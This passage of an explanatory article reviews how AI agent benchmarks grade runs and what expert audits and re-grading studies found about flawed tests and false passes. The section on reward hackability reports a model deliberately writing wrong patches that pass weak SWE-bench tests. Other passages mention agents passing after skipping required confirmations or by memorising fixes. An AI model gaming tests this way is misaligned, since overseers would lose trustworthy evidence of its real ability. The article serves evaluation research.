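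In one task the customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop's policy allows only one return or exchange per order. Davis would then prefer whichever option saves more, and wants to know the savings from both. Returning the bottle is worth $54.04 and the exchange $41.64. To pass, the agent has to return the bottle, make no other change to the database, and include "54.04" and "41.64" in its messages. The checker multiplies two results:

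$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}},$$

where $r_{\text{action}}$ is 1 if the final database is identical to the expected one, and $r_{\text{output}}$ is 1 if the messages contain every required string. Either is otherwise 0, so an agent that makes the right return but leaves out one amount fails.

The check on messages is crude. An agent that returned the bottle but told Davis the two amounts the wrong way round would still pass. WebArena uses a model judge for travel times to catch this kind of swap. An agent that rounded the amounts to the nearest dollar would fail, although Davis might not mind.

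Comparing whole databases is fair only if each task has just one acceptable outcome. If Davis had two payment cards and no stated preference, the simulated customer might choose different cards in different runs, and an agent that handled the request perfectly would sometimes fail. Yao and colleagues therefore ran trial conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, read the results, and rewrote each customer's instructions until they saw no ambiguity. They ran each shop task more than 40 times and re-examined the tasks with few or no successes.

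Some tasks were still ambiguous. In one set of 115 runs with GPT-4o, 40 failed, and Yao and colleagues traced four of these failures to typos or unclear instructions in the tasks, which they then fixed. They examined only the failures, so they could not have found runs that passed wrongly. They do acknowledge one way this can happen. The policy requires the customer's confirmation before a return, but an agent that skips this step leaves the same database as one that asks.

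In another experiment from the τ-bench paper, removing the written policy from GPT-4o's instructions lowered its score on the airline tasks from 33.2% to 10.8%, but its score on the shop tasks fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%. Many of the shop's rules match common sense, and the tools block some violations. A pass on a shop task is therefore weak evidence that an agent can follow unfamiliar rules, which is one of the abilities τ-bench is meant to test. Tasks where the agent should refuse a request and change nothing have a related weakness, because an agent that does nothing leaves the database in the same state.

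GPT-4o had the best τ-bench scores in 2024, at 61.2% for the shop and 35.2% for the airline. *MUA-RL* (2025) describes the successor, τ²-bench, which adds a telecoms company where the customer can also use tools. The final state then depends on both the agent and the simulated customer, so the agent may fail because the customer made a mistake.

### AppWorld: checking for unwanted changes

When a benchmark compares whole databases, any stray change fails the run. Most checkers examine only the part of the state relevant to the task, so they miss damage elsewhere. AppWorld adds separate checks for such damage.

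AppWorld has 750 tasks set in simplified versions of nine everyday apps, including Amazon, Gmail and the payment app Venmo. The agent operates the apps by writing code, about 50 lines for a typical task according to *ProST* (2025). The checker tests the final database against hand-written assertions, which are statements that must be true if the agent did the task. If the task is to pay back a friend, an assertion might be that the payment exists. That assertion would still hold if the agent also paid a stranger, but *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) notes that AppWorld's tests also cover unintended changes.

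A little notation makes the difference between these designs clearer. Let $\Delta$ be the set of changes the agent made, $R$ the changes the task requires and $A$ the changes it allows. A run should pass if

$$R \subseteq \Delta \subseteq A,$$

that is, if the agent made every required change and none that the task rules out. WebArena's keyword checks cover only the left-hand side, so an agent that posted its question and then deleted someone else's post would pass. In τ-bench, $R$ and $A$ are the same set, because only one final database is correct. AppWorld's separate tests for unintended changes allow $A$ to be larger than $R$. SWE-bench's pass-to-pass tests also cover part of the right-hand side.

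$A$ is hard to write down. Suppose the agent has to open an email to find out how much it owes the friend, and the app then marks the email as read. A test that forbids every change outside Venmo would fail the agent for this change, while a test that ignores the inbox would pass an agent that deleted every email in it.

### AgentBench: eight environments and one score

*AgentBench* combines most of these kinds of grading. It reports a score for each model in each of its eight environments, along with an overall score.

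| Environment | How the benchmark grades a run | GPT-4's score | Average of all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Scripts check the state of the system or the agent's answer | 42.4 | 10.8 |
| Database | Compares the edited table with the correct one, or matches the answer exactly | 32.0 | 13.0 |
| Knowledge graph (a database of linked facts) | F1: overlap between the agent's answers and the reference answers | 58.8 | 13.9 |
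| Digital card game | 70% win rate, 30% damage done to the opponent | 74.5 | 12.0 |
| Lateral-thinking puzzles | Game progress: the share of a hidden story's key points that the agent guesses | 16.6 | 3.5 |
| Household tasks | Whether a simulated house reaches the required state | 78.0 | 13.0 |
| Web shopping | How closely the purchase matches the request | 61.1 | 30.7 |
| Web browsing | The share of steps that match a recording | 29.0 | 11.6 |

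The benchmark grades household tasks and most operating-system and database tasks by the state the agent leaves behind. To grade a database edit, the checker computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the data, for the agent's table and for the correct one, and requires the two to match. The card game and web shopping are also graded on outcome, but with partial credit. The other three environments compare text or steps. Web browsing, for example, keeps Mind2Web's method of comparing the agent's actions with recorded ones.

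A plain average of these scores would depend heavily on web shopping, where most models score high. *AgentBench* therefore divides each score $x_i$ by the average $m_i$ of the 27 models in its first experiments, then averages the eight results:

$$\text{overall} = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} \frac{x_i}{m_i}.$$

GPT-4's overall score of 4.01 means it did about four times as well as the average model. The score doesn't show what share of tasks GPT-4 completed. The three environments that compare text or steps contribute 1.43 of the 4.01.

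Dividing by the average also gives the most weight to the tasks models did worst at in 2023. One point in the puzzles counts as much as nearly nine points in web shopping (30.7 / 3.5). A new model that completed 10 percentage points more of the household tasks but guessed 3 percentage points fewer of the puzzles' key points would get a lower overall score, even though it would be the better agent for most purposes.

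The environments also handle formatting errors differently. In the database tasks, a reply in the wrong format ends the run. This happened in 53.3% of runs across all models, though many of those models may have known how to query the database. In the household tasks, the harness replaces an invalid reply with the most similar valid action, as measured by the translation metric BLEU, so a clumsily worded command can still work. Part of the difference between a model's scores in these two environments may therefore come from the harness.

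Reading the eight scores separately is more informative. Researchers still use the individual environments this way. For example, *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026) lists a metric for each one.

### The errors each kind of checker invites

Most of these benchmarks combine several kinds of checker, and each kind tends to go wrong in its own way.

| Checker | Likely false pass | Likely false fail |
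|---|---|---|
| Tests (SWE-bench, AppWorld) | The work is wrong somewhere that no test covers | A test requires a detail that the task never mentioned |
| Database comparison (τ-bench, AgentBench's database edits) | The records are right, but the agent broke a rule on the way | The agent reached a different acceptable outcome |
| Page or file inspection (WebArena, OSWorld) | The required words or settings are there, but in the wrong context or beside other damage | The right content is in a form or place that the checker doesn't recognise |
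| String match (WebArena, τ-bench) | The right string appears among wrong statements | The answer is right but in different words |
| Model judge (WebArena, OSWorld 2.0) | A wrong answer is plausible enough to convince the judge | The judge misunderstands an unusual but correct answer |

Designers can often reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. Any answer that passes an exact match also passes a must-include check for the same string. Switching from exact match to must-include can therefore only lower the false-fail rate $f$ and raise the false-pass rate $g$, if it changes them at all. The formula for the observed rate implies that false passes affect the scores of weak agents more, while false fails affect those of strong agents more.

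τ-bench escapes part of this trade-off through its choice of tasks. A strict comparison does little harm when only one outcome is correct. The price is realism, because real customers often leave details open, and an agent that makes a sensible choice for them is doing its job. OSWorld 2.0 keeps some open-ended work and pays for it with model judges and a longer audit.

To enforce τ-bench's confirmation rule, a checker would have to read the trajectory. Yao and colleagues suggest that a language model could do this, but its mistakes would be harder to predict than those of a database comparison.

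A model judge's mistakes may also favour some agents over others. In *AgentBench*'s puzzles, GPT-3.5 Turbo plays the host and decides what the agent has guessed. It was sometimes more lenient than human graders on two secondary measures, especially towards open-source models, although *AgentBench* describes the main measure, game progress, as matching human grading. The risk is greater when the judge and the agent are the same model. In the OSWorld 2.0 runs that *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) reports, Qwen3.7-Plus was the agent, the simulated user and the judge. If it misunderstands what makes an email appropriate, it may write a bad email and then approve it.

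## What experts find when they review the tasks and tests

Each kind of checker is prone to certain errors. Experts can find out how many tasks in a benchmark have them by reading each task's instruction, tests and reference solution side by side, and asking whether correct work could fail or bad work could pass. OpenAI has published two audits of this kind for code benchmarks, and Epoch AI has published one for OSWorld.

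### Narrow and wide tests in SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026 the top scores on SWE-bench Verified were rising slowly, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the benchmark. It ran o3, one of its older models, 64 times and selected 138 tasks that the model did not solve consistently. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every problem the engineers flagged. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that 59.4% of the 138 tasks had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions.

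In 35.5% of the tasks, the flaw was what OpenAI calls a narrow test, which accepts only one way of doing what the description requests. One example comes from Pylint, a program that looks for mistakes in Python code and includes a tool, pyreverse, that draws diagrams of how a program is organised. A user complained that pyreverse ignored type hints, the labels programmers use to mark what kind of value a variable holds. The maintainers' fix added a helper function called `get_annotation`, and their tests import that function by name, although the issue never mentions it.

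An agent can make pyreverse read type hints correctly without creating a function of that name. The test file then stops with an import error before any tests run, so the agent fails even if its diagrams are correct. SWE-bench's builders tried to exclude tasks whose tests call something that only the fix introduces, but they missed this one.

Another 18.8% of the tasks had wide tests, which check for things the description doesn't request. SymPy, a mathematics library, has a function called `nthroot_mod` that solves equations of the form

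$$x^n \equiv a \pmod p,$$

meaning that $x^n$ and $a$ leave the same remainder when divided by $p$. If $a$ is a multiple of $p$, then $x = 0$ is a solution, but the function left it out. The issue gives the example $a = 17^2$, $n = 5$, $p = 17$, where both $17^2$ and $0^5$ leave a remainder of zero. An agent that reads this issue has a small, clear job to do. However, the pull request behind the task fixed three separate issues with the function, and its release note announces support for composite moduli (values of $p$ that aren't prime). The tests cover all three issues. In OpenAI's runs, models often made the fix that the description requested and then failed the tests for the other two.

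The remaining 5.1% had flaws that fit neither group.

Both examples have some outside support. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent inspect tasks from 168 benchmarks. Without seeing OpenAI's post or searching the web, the agent flagged the Pylint and SymPy tasks as seriously flawed. People checked 25 of the major problems the agent reported in SWE-bench Verified and fully confirmed 92% of them.

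### How much of the benchmark is flawed

The 59.4% figure covers only the 138 tasks that OpenAI reviewed. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. The other 362 tasks were not reviewed in this audit, so 16.4% is a minimum for the whole benchmark if OpenAI's engineers judged correctly.

The flaw rate should be much higher among the 138 tasks than among the rest, because unfair tests are one reason models keep failing a task. Suppose the benchmark had 100 flawed tasks and 400 sound ones, and o3 struggled with 82 of the flawed tasks and 56 of the sound ones. OpenAI would then have picked out 138 tasks and found 59.4% of them flawed, even though only 20% of the whole benchmark was flawed.

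Eight months earlier, Brand and Denain (2025) had reached a lower estimate in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a report for Epoch AI. They examined 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading agents had solved, and judged 14 invalid. If that rate held for all 85, about 6% of the benchmark would be invalid. If it also held for tasks that only one or two of the agents had solved, the figure would be 10%. They settled on a range of 5% to 10%.

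They had counted doubtful cases as invalid to get an upper bound, yet OpenAI's minimum is well above it. Some of the difference arises because OpenAI started from a larger group of tasks, but its engineers also found a higher share of them flawed, 59% against 35%. OpenAI had at least six people look at each task and a second team confirm what they found, which gave its reviewers more chances to notice a problem.

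OpenAI described the 82 flawed tasks as extremely difficult or impossible, even for the most capable model or person. Claude Mythos 5 must have passed at least 59 of them, because it scored 95.5% and failed only 22 or 23 tasks in total. If all 82 were impossible, no agent could score above 83.6%. That limit had looked like a good explanation for the slowdown when the top score was 80.9%.

Some of those passes may be fair. OpenAI acknowledged that a model with detailed knowledge of Pylint's code might produce the name `get_annotation` independently. But a model can also pass a narrow test because it has memorised the original fix. OpenAI tested for memorisation and found that leading models could reproduce some fixes. The same test can therefore wrongly fail an older model and pass a newer one that has memorised the fix.

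### Two reviews of SWE-Bench Pro

When OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks, the results were no better, even though the benchmark's rewritten descriptions and lists of requirements should have removed many mismatches between what the agent reads and what the tests check.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that examined each task's instructions, its tests and models' attempts to solve it, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then reviewed those 286 in two ways. AI agents investigated each task several times, with access to the repository so they could run tests and study the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final judgement. This review classed 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the 731 tasks. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task, forming a view from the description, the tests and the gold patch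 before looking at the filter's analysis. They classed 249 as broken, or 34.1% of the 731. OpenAI summarised the two results as about 30%.

It sorted the defects into four types:

- Overly strict tests enforce details of the solution that the description leaves open. OpenAI had previously called these narrow tests.
- Underspecified prompts leave out requirements that the tests enforce and that nobody could reasonably infer. OpenAI had previously called this problem wide tests.
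- Low-coverage tests check too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete solution can pass.
- Misleading prompts point the agent towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

Describing the problem as underspecified prompts rather than wide tests shifts the blame from the tests to the description, but the mismatch between them is the same. One could repair the SymPy task by deleting the tests for the other two issues, which would make the task smaller, or by adding those issues to the description, which would keep its difficulty.

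A misleading prompt does more harm than a vague one, because the agents that follow it most carefully fail. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) describes such a case in SWE-bench Verified. According to the issue, Pylint should stop storing its data in its own folder and follow a Linux convention that puts program data in `~/.local/share`. The test instead requires the folder for cached files. None of the top 30 submissions on the public leaderboard passed.

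Of the four defects, only low-coverage tests mainly cause false passes. The engineers chose this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. The gap suggests that AI reviewers overlook weak tests more often than unfair ones.

When OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro, it attributed the problems to the source of the tasks. They come from issues and pull requests, which people write to work with each other, often through long discussions. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write benchmark tasks from scratch. This would probably reduce the problem but not eliminate it, since Terminal-Bench's tasks were written that way and several still needed repairs.

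### Serious errors in OSWorld

Epoch AI reviewed OSWorld with a much smaller team. One reviewer checked 361 tasks, excluding only the eight that need a Google account, and another gave a second opinion on a random sample. They found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks. That is lower than either of OpenAI's results, but two people may miss errors that a panel of five or six would catch.

Some errors are simple mistakes. One task asks for a median price with missing values replaced by the average. The stored answer is 24.93, but Epoch AI calculated 25.27. Another task refers to an "IMDB Top 30 list" that Epoch AI couldn't identify. In a third, a user asks for advice about a website that opens whenever Chrome starts, but the checker tests whether the agent changed the settings.

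Other errors come from checkers that are too strict or too lenient. One task asks for rental cars in Boston from the 10th to the 11th of next month, but the checker also requires a pick-up and return time of noon, which the instruction doesn't mention. This is the same defect as SymPy's wide tests. In another task, the user can't click on the right spreadsheet cell because the cells are too big, and asks the agent to zoom out a little. The sheet starts at 260%, and the checker accepts any lower figure, so an agent could shrink it to an unreadable 10% and pass.

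The roughly 10% of tasks that depend on live web data can also become invalid after the review. For example, to grade a search for the cheapest hotel in New York, the checker looks for elements at exact positions in the code of TripAdvisor's page, so a change to the page can break the check. The benchmark's maintainers also revised about another 10% of the instructions after the large update of July 2025. An error rate for OSWorld therefore applies only to the version reviewed, at the time of the review.

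### Tasks that don't need the graphical interface

Epoch AI found that about 15% of OSWorld's tasks need only a terminal. In one, the agent has to use the command line to force a frozen word processor to quit. In another, it has to install a VS Code extension, which takes a single command. In a further 30% of tasks, the agent can replace most of the clicking with terminal commands and Python scripts. For example, to fill every blank cell in a table with the value above it, the agent has to find out which spreadsheet is open, but a short script can do the rest.

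The checker is right to pass these runs, because the blank cells are filled as the user wanted. The false-pass and false-fail rates in the earlier formula stay the same, but the meaning of the true success rate $p$ changes, because the agent can succeed by using a different ability from the one people associate with OSWorld. In Zhu and colleagues' terms, the issue is task validity, which depends on what the benchmark is for. A script is a perfectly good method if OSWorld tests whether an agent can get things done on a computer, but nearly half of its tasks provide weak evidence if it tests whether an agent can work a graphical interface.

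A new model that writes better Python but is no better with a mouse could therefore gain points on up to 45% of the tasks. According to Epoch AI, agents with tools for running code score considerably higher on the official leaderboard than agents restricted to the graphical interface. Removing those tools doesn't fully prevent agents from using code. Claude Sonnet 4, running without a code tool, still installed Python packages for handling spreadsheets.

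OSWorld's checkers treat such shortcuts inconsistently. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) describes runs on OSWorld-Verified in which the agent did the work with shell commands and the checker failed it for not using the graphical interface. The paper treats these verdicts as false fails, but someone measuring skill with a graphical interface could reasonably call them correct.

### How far reviewers disagree

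Experts often disagree about whether a task is fair. The best evidence comes from the 1,699 tasks that developers rated for OpenAI when it selected SWE-bench Verified. Three developers rated each task, and *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) counts how often they agreed about a flaw. At least one developer considered the description too vague in about 650 tasks, but all three did in only 61. At least one considered the tests unfair in about 1,040 tasks, and all three did in 321.

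OpenAI discarded any task that even one developer voted against, but some bad tasks still got through. All three developers had accepted the tests in 660 tasks. When two researchers reread those tasks for *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?*, they removed 148 (22%), mainly because the tests require an exact error message that the description doesn't give. Three people can all miss this flaw because an exact message looks so normal in a test that none of them thinks about it.

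Many disagreements are about how much a competent person should infer. In one task that Brand and Denain counted as invalid, the issue reports a failure with negative hours, but the tests also check negative minutes. Aggarwal and Hu's definition requires a proper fix to handle closely related inputs, and by that standard the tests look fair. Neither view is unreasonable, since most colleagues would expect a programmer who fixed the hours to fix the minutes too, but the issue mentions only hours.

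Epoch AI's two reviewers had a similar disagreement about a task that asks the agent to align a text box on a slide to the right. One thought it was unclear whether to move the box or the text inside it. The other thought "align" normally refers to the text, which is what the checker expects. They noticed that when they disagreed, whoever knew more about the usual conventions for slides, images or code was less likely to call the task hopelessly ambiguous.

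That pattern may help explain why OpenAI's engineers classed 49 more SWE-Bench Pro tasks as broken than the agent-assisted review did. The agents could search the repository for conventions that settle an unclear point, while the engineers began with only the description, the tests and the gold patch. Even so, "not broken" was not the engineers' most common label for any of the 286 tasks, so the 37 they left out of their total were presumably close calls. The two reviews also sometimes differed over what was wrong with a task. The engineers' judgements matched 74% of the defect types that the agent-assisted review assigned.

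Reviewers don't agree much more when they can see an agent's finished run. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, two groups of people judged the same 104 cases and agreed on 85.6% of them. Their kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement. Differences of a few percentage points between audits therefore deserve little attention, but the gap between 6% and 16% for SWE-bench Verified is larger than that.

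### Flaws outside the reviewed tasks

OpenAI's two audits can't show how many flaws the unreviewed tasks contain. Aggarwal and Hu tried to find out with two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Each model read a task's description and tests, but not the gold patch, and rated how far the tests go beyond the description. The method flagged a task only if both models rated it overspecified, a label that covers both narrow and wide tests. On tasks already known to be overspecified or sound from earlier audits and agent results, it caught 89% of the overspecified ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones.

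It flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of those in the public part of SWE-Bench Pro when applied to every task. The table compares these rates with those from the expert reviews.

| Review | Tasks examined | Judged flawed | Share of examined tasks | Share of benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, Brand and Denain | 40 that five leading agents all failed | 14 | 35% | 5–10% (estimate) |
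| Verified, OpenAI | 138 that o3 did not solve consistently | 82 | 59% | at least 16% |
| Verified, Aggarwal and Hu | All 500 | 117 | 23% | 23% |
| Pro, OpenAI's agent-assisted review | 286 that a filter flagged | 200 | 70% | at least 27% |
| Pro, OpenAI's engineers | 286 that a filter flagged | 249 | 87% | at least 34% |
| Pro, Aggarwal and Hu | All 731 | 258 | 35% | 35% |

The earlier correction for error rates also applies to flaw detectors. With $f$ = 11% and $g$ = 4%, it changes the 23% for SWE-bench Verified by less than one percentage point. But Aggarwal and Hu measured these error rates on clear cases, and the disagreements among human reviewers show how many cases are unclear. They also had no SWE-Bench Pro tasks known to be sound, so the rate of wrong flags there is unknown. The 35% figure covers only overspecified tests, whereas OpenAI's totals also include low coverage, so the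 close match with the engineers' 34% is partly a coincidence.

Reviewers who only read a task also miss flaws that appear when the software runs. Wang and colleagues had their auditing agent inspect tasks from eight benchmarks twice, first with the task files alone and then with recorded runs as well. On average, the agent found only 53% of the major problems without the runs that it reported with them. When Scale AI later repaired SWE-Bench Pro, it changed or dropped 480 of the 731 tasks, nearly half of them only because of faults in the grading files (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026, *SWE-Bench Pro V2*).

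Weak tests are the hardest flaws to find by reading. A reviewer can see in the test file that a test requires a name the description never mentions, but will notice a missing check only by thinking of the mistake it would have caught. The SWE-bench Verified audit also had fewer weak tests to find, because OpenAI selected tasks that o3 often failed, and models tend to pass tasks with weak tests. The small number of false passes in that audit is therefore not evidence that false passes are rare.

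### From flawed tasks to wrong scores

A flaw changes an agent's score only if it changes a verdict. Let $q$ be the share of a benchmark's tasks that are flawed. Suppose an agent properly does a fraction $b$ of those tasks, and the checker passes it on a fraction $a$. The flaws then change its score by

$$q(a - b).$$

With $q$ = 16.4%, an agent that correctly solves 90% of the flawed tasks but passes the tests on only 30% of them loses almost 10 points. An agent that is equally good at fixing bugs, but happens to choose the names the tests require or remembers them, passes on all 90% and loses nothing.

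Expert review estimates $q$, but not $a$ or $b$. The checker for OSWorld's zoom task would accept a zoom level of 10%, but few agents would zoom out that far when asked to zoom out a little. In the experiments of *Agentic Reward Modeling*, a manual check of every run that OSWorld-Verified's checkers had passed found no false passes. Some overspecified tests are also harmless. Aggarwal and Hu's method flagged a few tasks that nearly every leading agent solves, apparently because agents usually make the choice that the test requires.

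Most of the flagged tasks are not like that. The top 30 submissions to SWE-bench Verified passed an average of 31% of the flagged tasks, compared with 88% of the others. The flagged tasks are harder on the whole, but the gap is more than 50 points even among tasks of similar difficulty. This gives a rough value for $a$ but not for $b$, since an agent that failed a flagged task may also have written a bad fix. Estimating $b$ requires regrading the agents' actual work.

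## What happens when finished runs are graded a second time

SWE-bench's public records include the patches that agents submitted, so researchers can grade passing patches again by a stricter method. Reviewing tasks can reveal weak tests, but re-grading also shows how often agents passed because of them.

### Reading the patches by hand

*SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) re-examined the 286 tasks in the full SWE-bench that SWE-agent, a scaffold running GPT-4, had officially solved. The logs showed that every test had passed for 251 of them. Three researchers independently compared the agent's patch for each of these 251 tasks with the gold patch and the issue. They judged 78 patches (31.1%) wrong, incomplete or in the wrong place. For another 82 (32.7%), the issue or the comments below it already contained the solution. Counting only the remaining 91 patches lowers the agent's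 score from 12.47% to 3.97%. The paper also reports a score of 5.49%, which counts the 35 patches left out of the review as correct.

Only the 78 patches in the first group can be false passes. The passes with leaked solutions are at most unearned, and only if the benchmark is meant to test whether the agent can find the fix itself. A solution in the comments also helps an agent only if its scaffold supplies them. On SWE-bench Verified, Aleithan and colleagues lowered the same agent's score from 22.4% to 10.0%, but more than half of that drop comes from leaked solutions. Removing only the 25 wrong or incomplete patches from the 112 that passed gives a score of 17.4%.

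Some of the 78 patches may be correct. Nine are included because they change different files or functions from the gold patch, which isn't an error in itself. Another, which adds reverse iteration to Django's ordered set, appears to be equivalent to the gold patch, although Aleithan and colleagues conclude that the results are entirely different. The gold patch reverses a dictionary whose keys are the set's members, and the agent's patch reverses those keys. In Python, both yield the keys in reverse order.

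### Generating more tests

Reading patches is slow, and someone has to do it again for every new agent. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) instead had GPT-4o write extra tests, which anyone can reuse. When an agent's patch and the gold patch gave different results on a new test, two of the researchers decided whether the original tests had been inadequate.

One example comes from seaborn, a plotting library, where a function that fits a curve to x and y values must handle missing data. The project's own test has missing values in both x and y, while the generated test has one only in x. One agent's patch removes missing values from x and y separately, so on the generated test it leaves two lists of different lengths and the function stops with an error.

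The new tests exposed 92 wrong patches on 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. *UTBoost* also describes a fault in the harness, which reads the test log to find out which tests passed. When a log entry ran over two lines, the harness could record a comment as the name of the test, which left the real test off the list of tests that a patch had to pass. Correcting the fault changed the lists for 54.2% of the tasks but exposed only 79 wrong patches.

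Together the two methods found 169 wrong patches among the roughly 7,500 that had passed, or about 2%. Correcting for these changed 11 of 45 positions on the leaderboard. Amazon's agent had led with 55.0%, ahead of a rival at 54.2%, but after the correction both scored 53.6%.

### Looking for differences in behaviour

A test catches a wrong patch only if it triggers the mistake. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) searched more directly for differences between each accepted patch and the gold patch. They examined 877 patches that three agents produced for SWE-bench Verified.

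They first ran all of each project's tests. SWE-bench's harness runs only the test files that the original fix changed, so it can miss damage elsewhere. Excluding tests of coding style, they found that 7.8% of the accepted patches broke something that worked with the original fix. Rejecting these patches alone lowers the agents' scores by an average of 4.5 percentage points.

They then had GPT-4o mini write tests designed to pass with one patch and fail with the other. To exclude flaky tests, they ran each test 20 times on both versions. The tests showed different behaviour in 260 patches (29.6%).

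A patch that behaves differently from the gold patch is not necessarily wrong. The researchers examined 77 of the 260 patches and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct. They could not decide about the other 51, because the issue doesn't specify the behaviour that differs. One of the wrong patches is for SymPy, which was rejecting valid points with an error about imaginary coordinates. The agent stopped the error by switching off the check under certain settings, so SymPy accepted points that do have imaginary coordinates. One of the undecided patches is for the plotting library Matplotlib, which crashed when users saved certain figures. The agent's patch fixes the crash, but reloaded figures lack the canvas (the object a figure is drawn on) that they have with the gold patch, and the issue doesn't mention reloaded figures.

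Extrapolating from the 22 wrong patches, Wang, Pradel and Liu estimate that 11.0% of accepted patches are wrong, which inflates scores by an average of 6.4 points (the abstract gives 6.2). If all the undecided patches were also wrong, the share would be about 31%. Writing more tests wouldn't narrow that range much, because the issues don't give enough information to decide whether those patches are correct.

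### Why the estimates range from 2% to 22%

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used a more aggressive method. GPT-5 wrote tests for code that the original tests never ran. It also introduced small, plausible errors into the gold patch and, wherever a flawed version passed, wrote a test to catch it. The researchers then ran the new tests on 11,041 accepted patches from the top 30 agents on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard at the end of 2025.

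| Study | Accepted patches | Second check | Judged wrong | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aleithan and colleagues | 112 from one agent | Reading by hand | 22% | 22.4% falls to 17.4% |
| *UTBoost* | About 7,500 from 45 agents | Generated tests, corrected log reading | 2% | Top score falls from 55.0% to 53.6% |
| Wang, Pradel and Liu | 877 from three agents | All project tests, generated tests, reading a sample | 11% (estimate) | Average fall of 6.4 points |
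| *SWE-ABS* | 11,041 from 30 agents | Generated tests aimed at likely mistakes | 20% | Average fall of 14.6 points |

All the figures in the table are for SWE-bench Verified, and those for Aleithan and colleagues exclude leaked solutions. Much of the variation comes from how thoroughly each study checked the patches. On the same 11,041 patches, the tests from *UTBoost* rejected 105 and those from *SWE-ABS* rejected 2,184. Under the *SWE-ABS* tests, the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth.

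A tougher test suite can also reject more good patches. *SWE-ABS* corrected its tests for 53 of the 500 tasks after an inspection found that they required details specific to the gold patch, but those tasks still account for 501 of the 2,184 rejections. Even the paper's leading example is debatable. For a Django change that passes a database password to another program, the added test rejects 25 patches because they fail if the password is a number rather than text. The change as described in the paper doesn't mention numeric passwords, so a reviewer might reject the test as too narrow.

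The share of passes that are wrong also differs from the false-pass rate $g$, which is the share of unsuccessful attempts that pass. If each study's judgements are correct, $g$ on SWE-bench Verified is about 6% for the agent that Aleithan and colleagues examined, 13% for the three agents that Wang, Pradel and Liu examined, and 36% for the 30 agents in *SWE-ABS*. The increase is partly due to stricter methods. $g$ can also rise as agents improve, because more of their failures are near misses.

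### Do higher scores on weakly tested tasks mean exploitation?

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how many tasks accept a deliberately wrong patch. Claude Sonnet 4 tried to write such patches for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and succeeded on 14, which Rajan reports as 28.5%. It succeeded on nine in the first round and on five more after seeing why its earlier attempts had failed. Running the patches confirmed that they pass, but the claim that they are wrong depends mainly on Claude having followed its instructions to write wrong ones. The sample also covers only two of the benchmark's 12 projects, so the rate may not hold for the rest.

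The 28.5% is a share of tasks, not of real agents' passes. To connect the two, Rajan compared how 134 leaderboard submissions did on the 14 "hackable" tasks with how they did on the other 35. Their pass rate was 25.6 points higher on the hackable tasks, and still 14.1 points higher among tasks that developers had rated equally difficult. Rajan takes this as evidence that agents more often pass with wrong patches on the hackable tasks.

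The formula for the observed pass rate allows other explanations. Suppose the agents pass 60% of the ordinary tasks and 74% of the hackable ones. Each row below produces exactly that gap.

| Explanation | Ordinary tasks | Hackable tasks |
|---|---|---|
| More false passes | $p$ = 60%, no errors | $p$ = 60%, $g$ = 35% |
| Easier tasks | $p$ = 60%, no errors | $p$ = 74%, no errors |
| Fewer false fails | $p$ = 74%, $f$ = 19% | $p$ = 74%, no errors |

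Comparing tasks with the same difficulty rating makes the second explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because each rating covers a wide range of times a developer would need. The third is plausible because a test suite that checks little will reject few patches, good or bad.

Chance is a further possibility. Rajan reports a 95% confidence interval of 11.8 to 16.5 points, and the gap goes the same way for 123 of the 134 submissions. But all 134 attempted the same 49 tasks. If the 14 hackable tasks happen to be easy for some unrelated reason, nearly every agent will do better on them, and adding more agents won't remove the effect. Suppose the share of agents that solve a task typically varies by 35 points from task to task. The standard error of the gap between the two groups is then

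$$35 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{14} + \tfrac{1}{35}} \approx 11 \text{ points},$$

so a 14-point gap would not be unusual.

Re-grading the submissions on those 14 tasks would show how many of the passes are false, but Rajan did not do this. A false pass isn't necessarily exploitation, because the agents normally don't see the hidden tests, and an honest but incomplete fix can pass a weak test.

Re-grading would also require sound tests, and models often write bad ones. When Rajan had a model write tests to block the wrong patches, 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result failed even with the gold patch. One was written as if a Django function that encodes HTML decoded it. Running each test on the gold patch first catches errors like this, but it doesn't catch tests that accept the gold patch and reject other good fixes.

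### Web checkers against human judges

For web agents, people have re-graded failed runs as well as successful ones. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRewardBench*, collected 1,302 runs by four models on five web benchmarks, and six experts judged from the screenshots and actions whether each run had succeeded. A second person also judged some of the WebArena runs and agreed with the first 89.3% of the time.

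Studies like this report precision, the share of passes that are real successes, and recall, the share of real successes that pass. Recall is therefore $1 - f$. Together they show how far a checker distorts the overall success rate:

$$\text{observed rate} = p \times \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}}.$$

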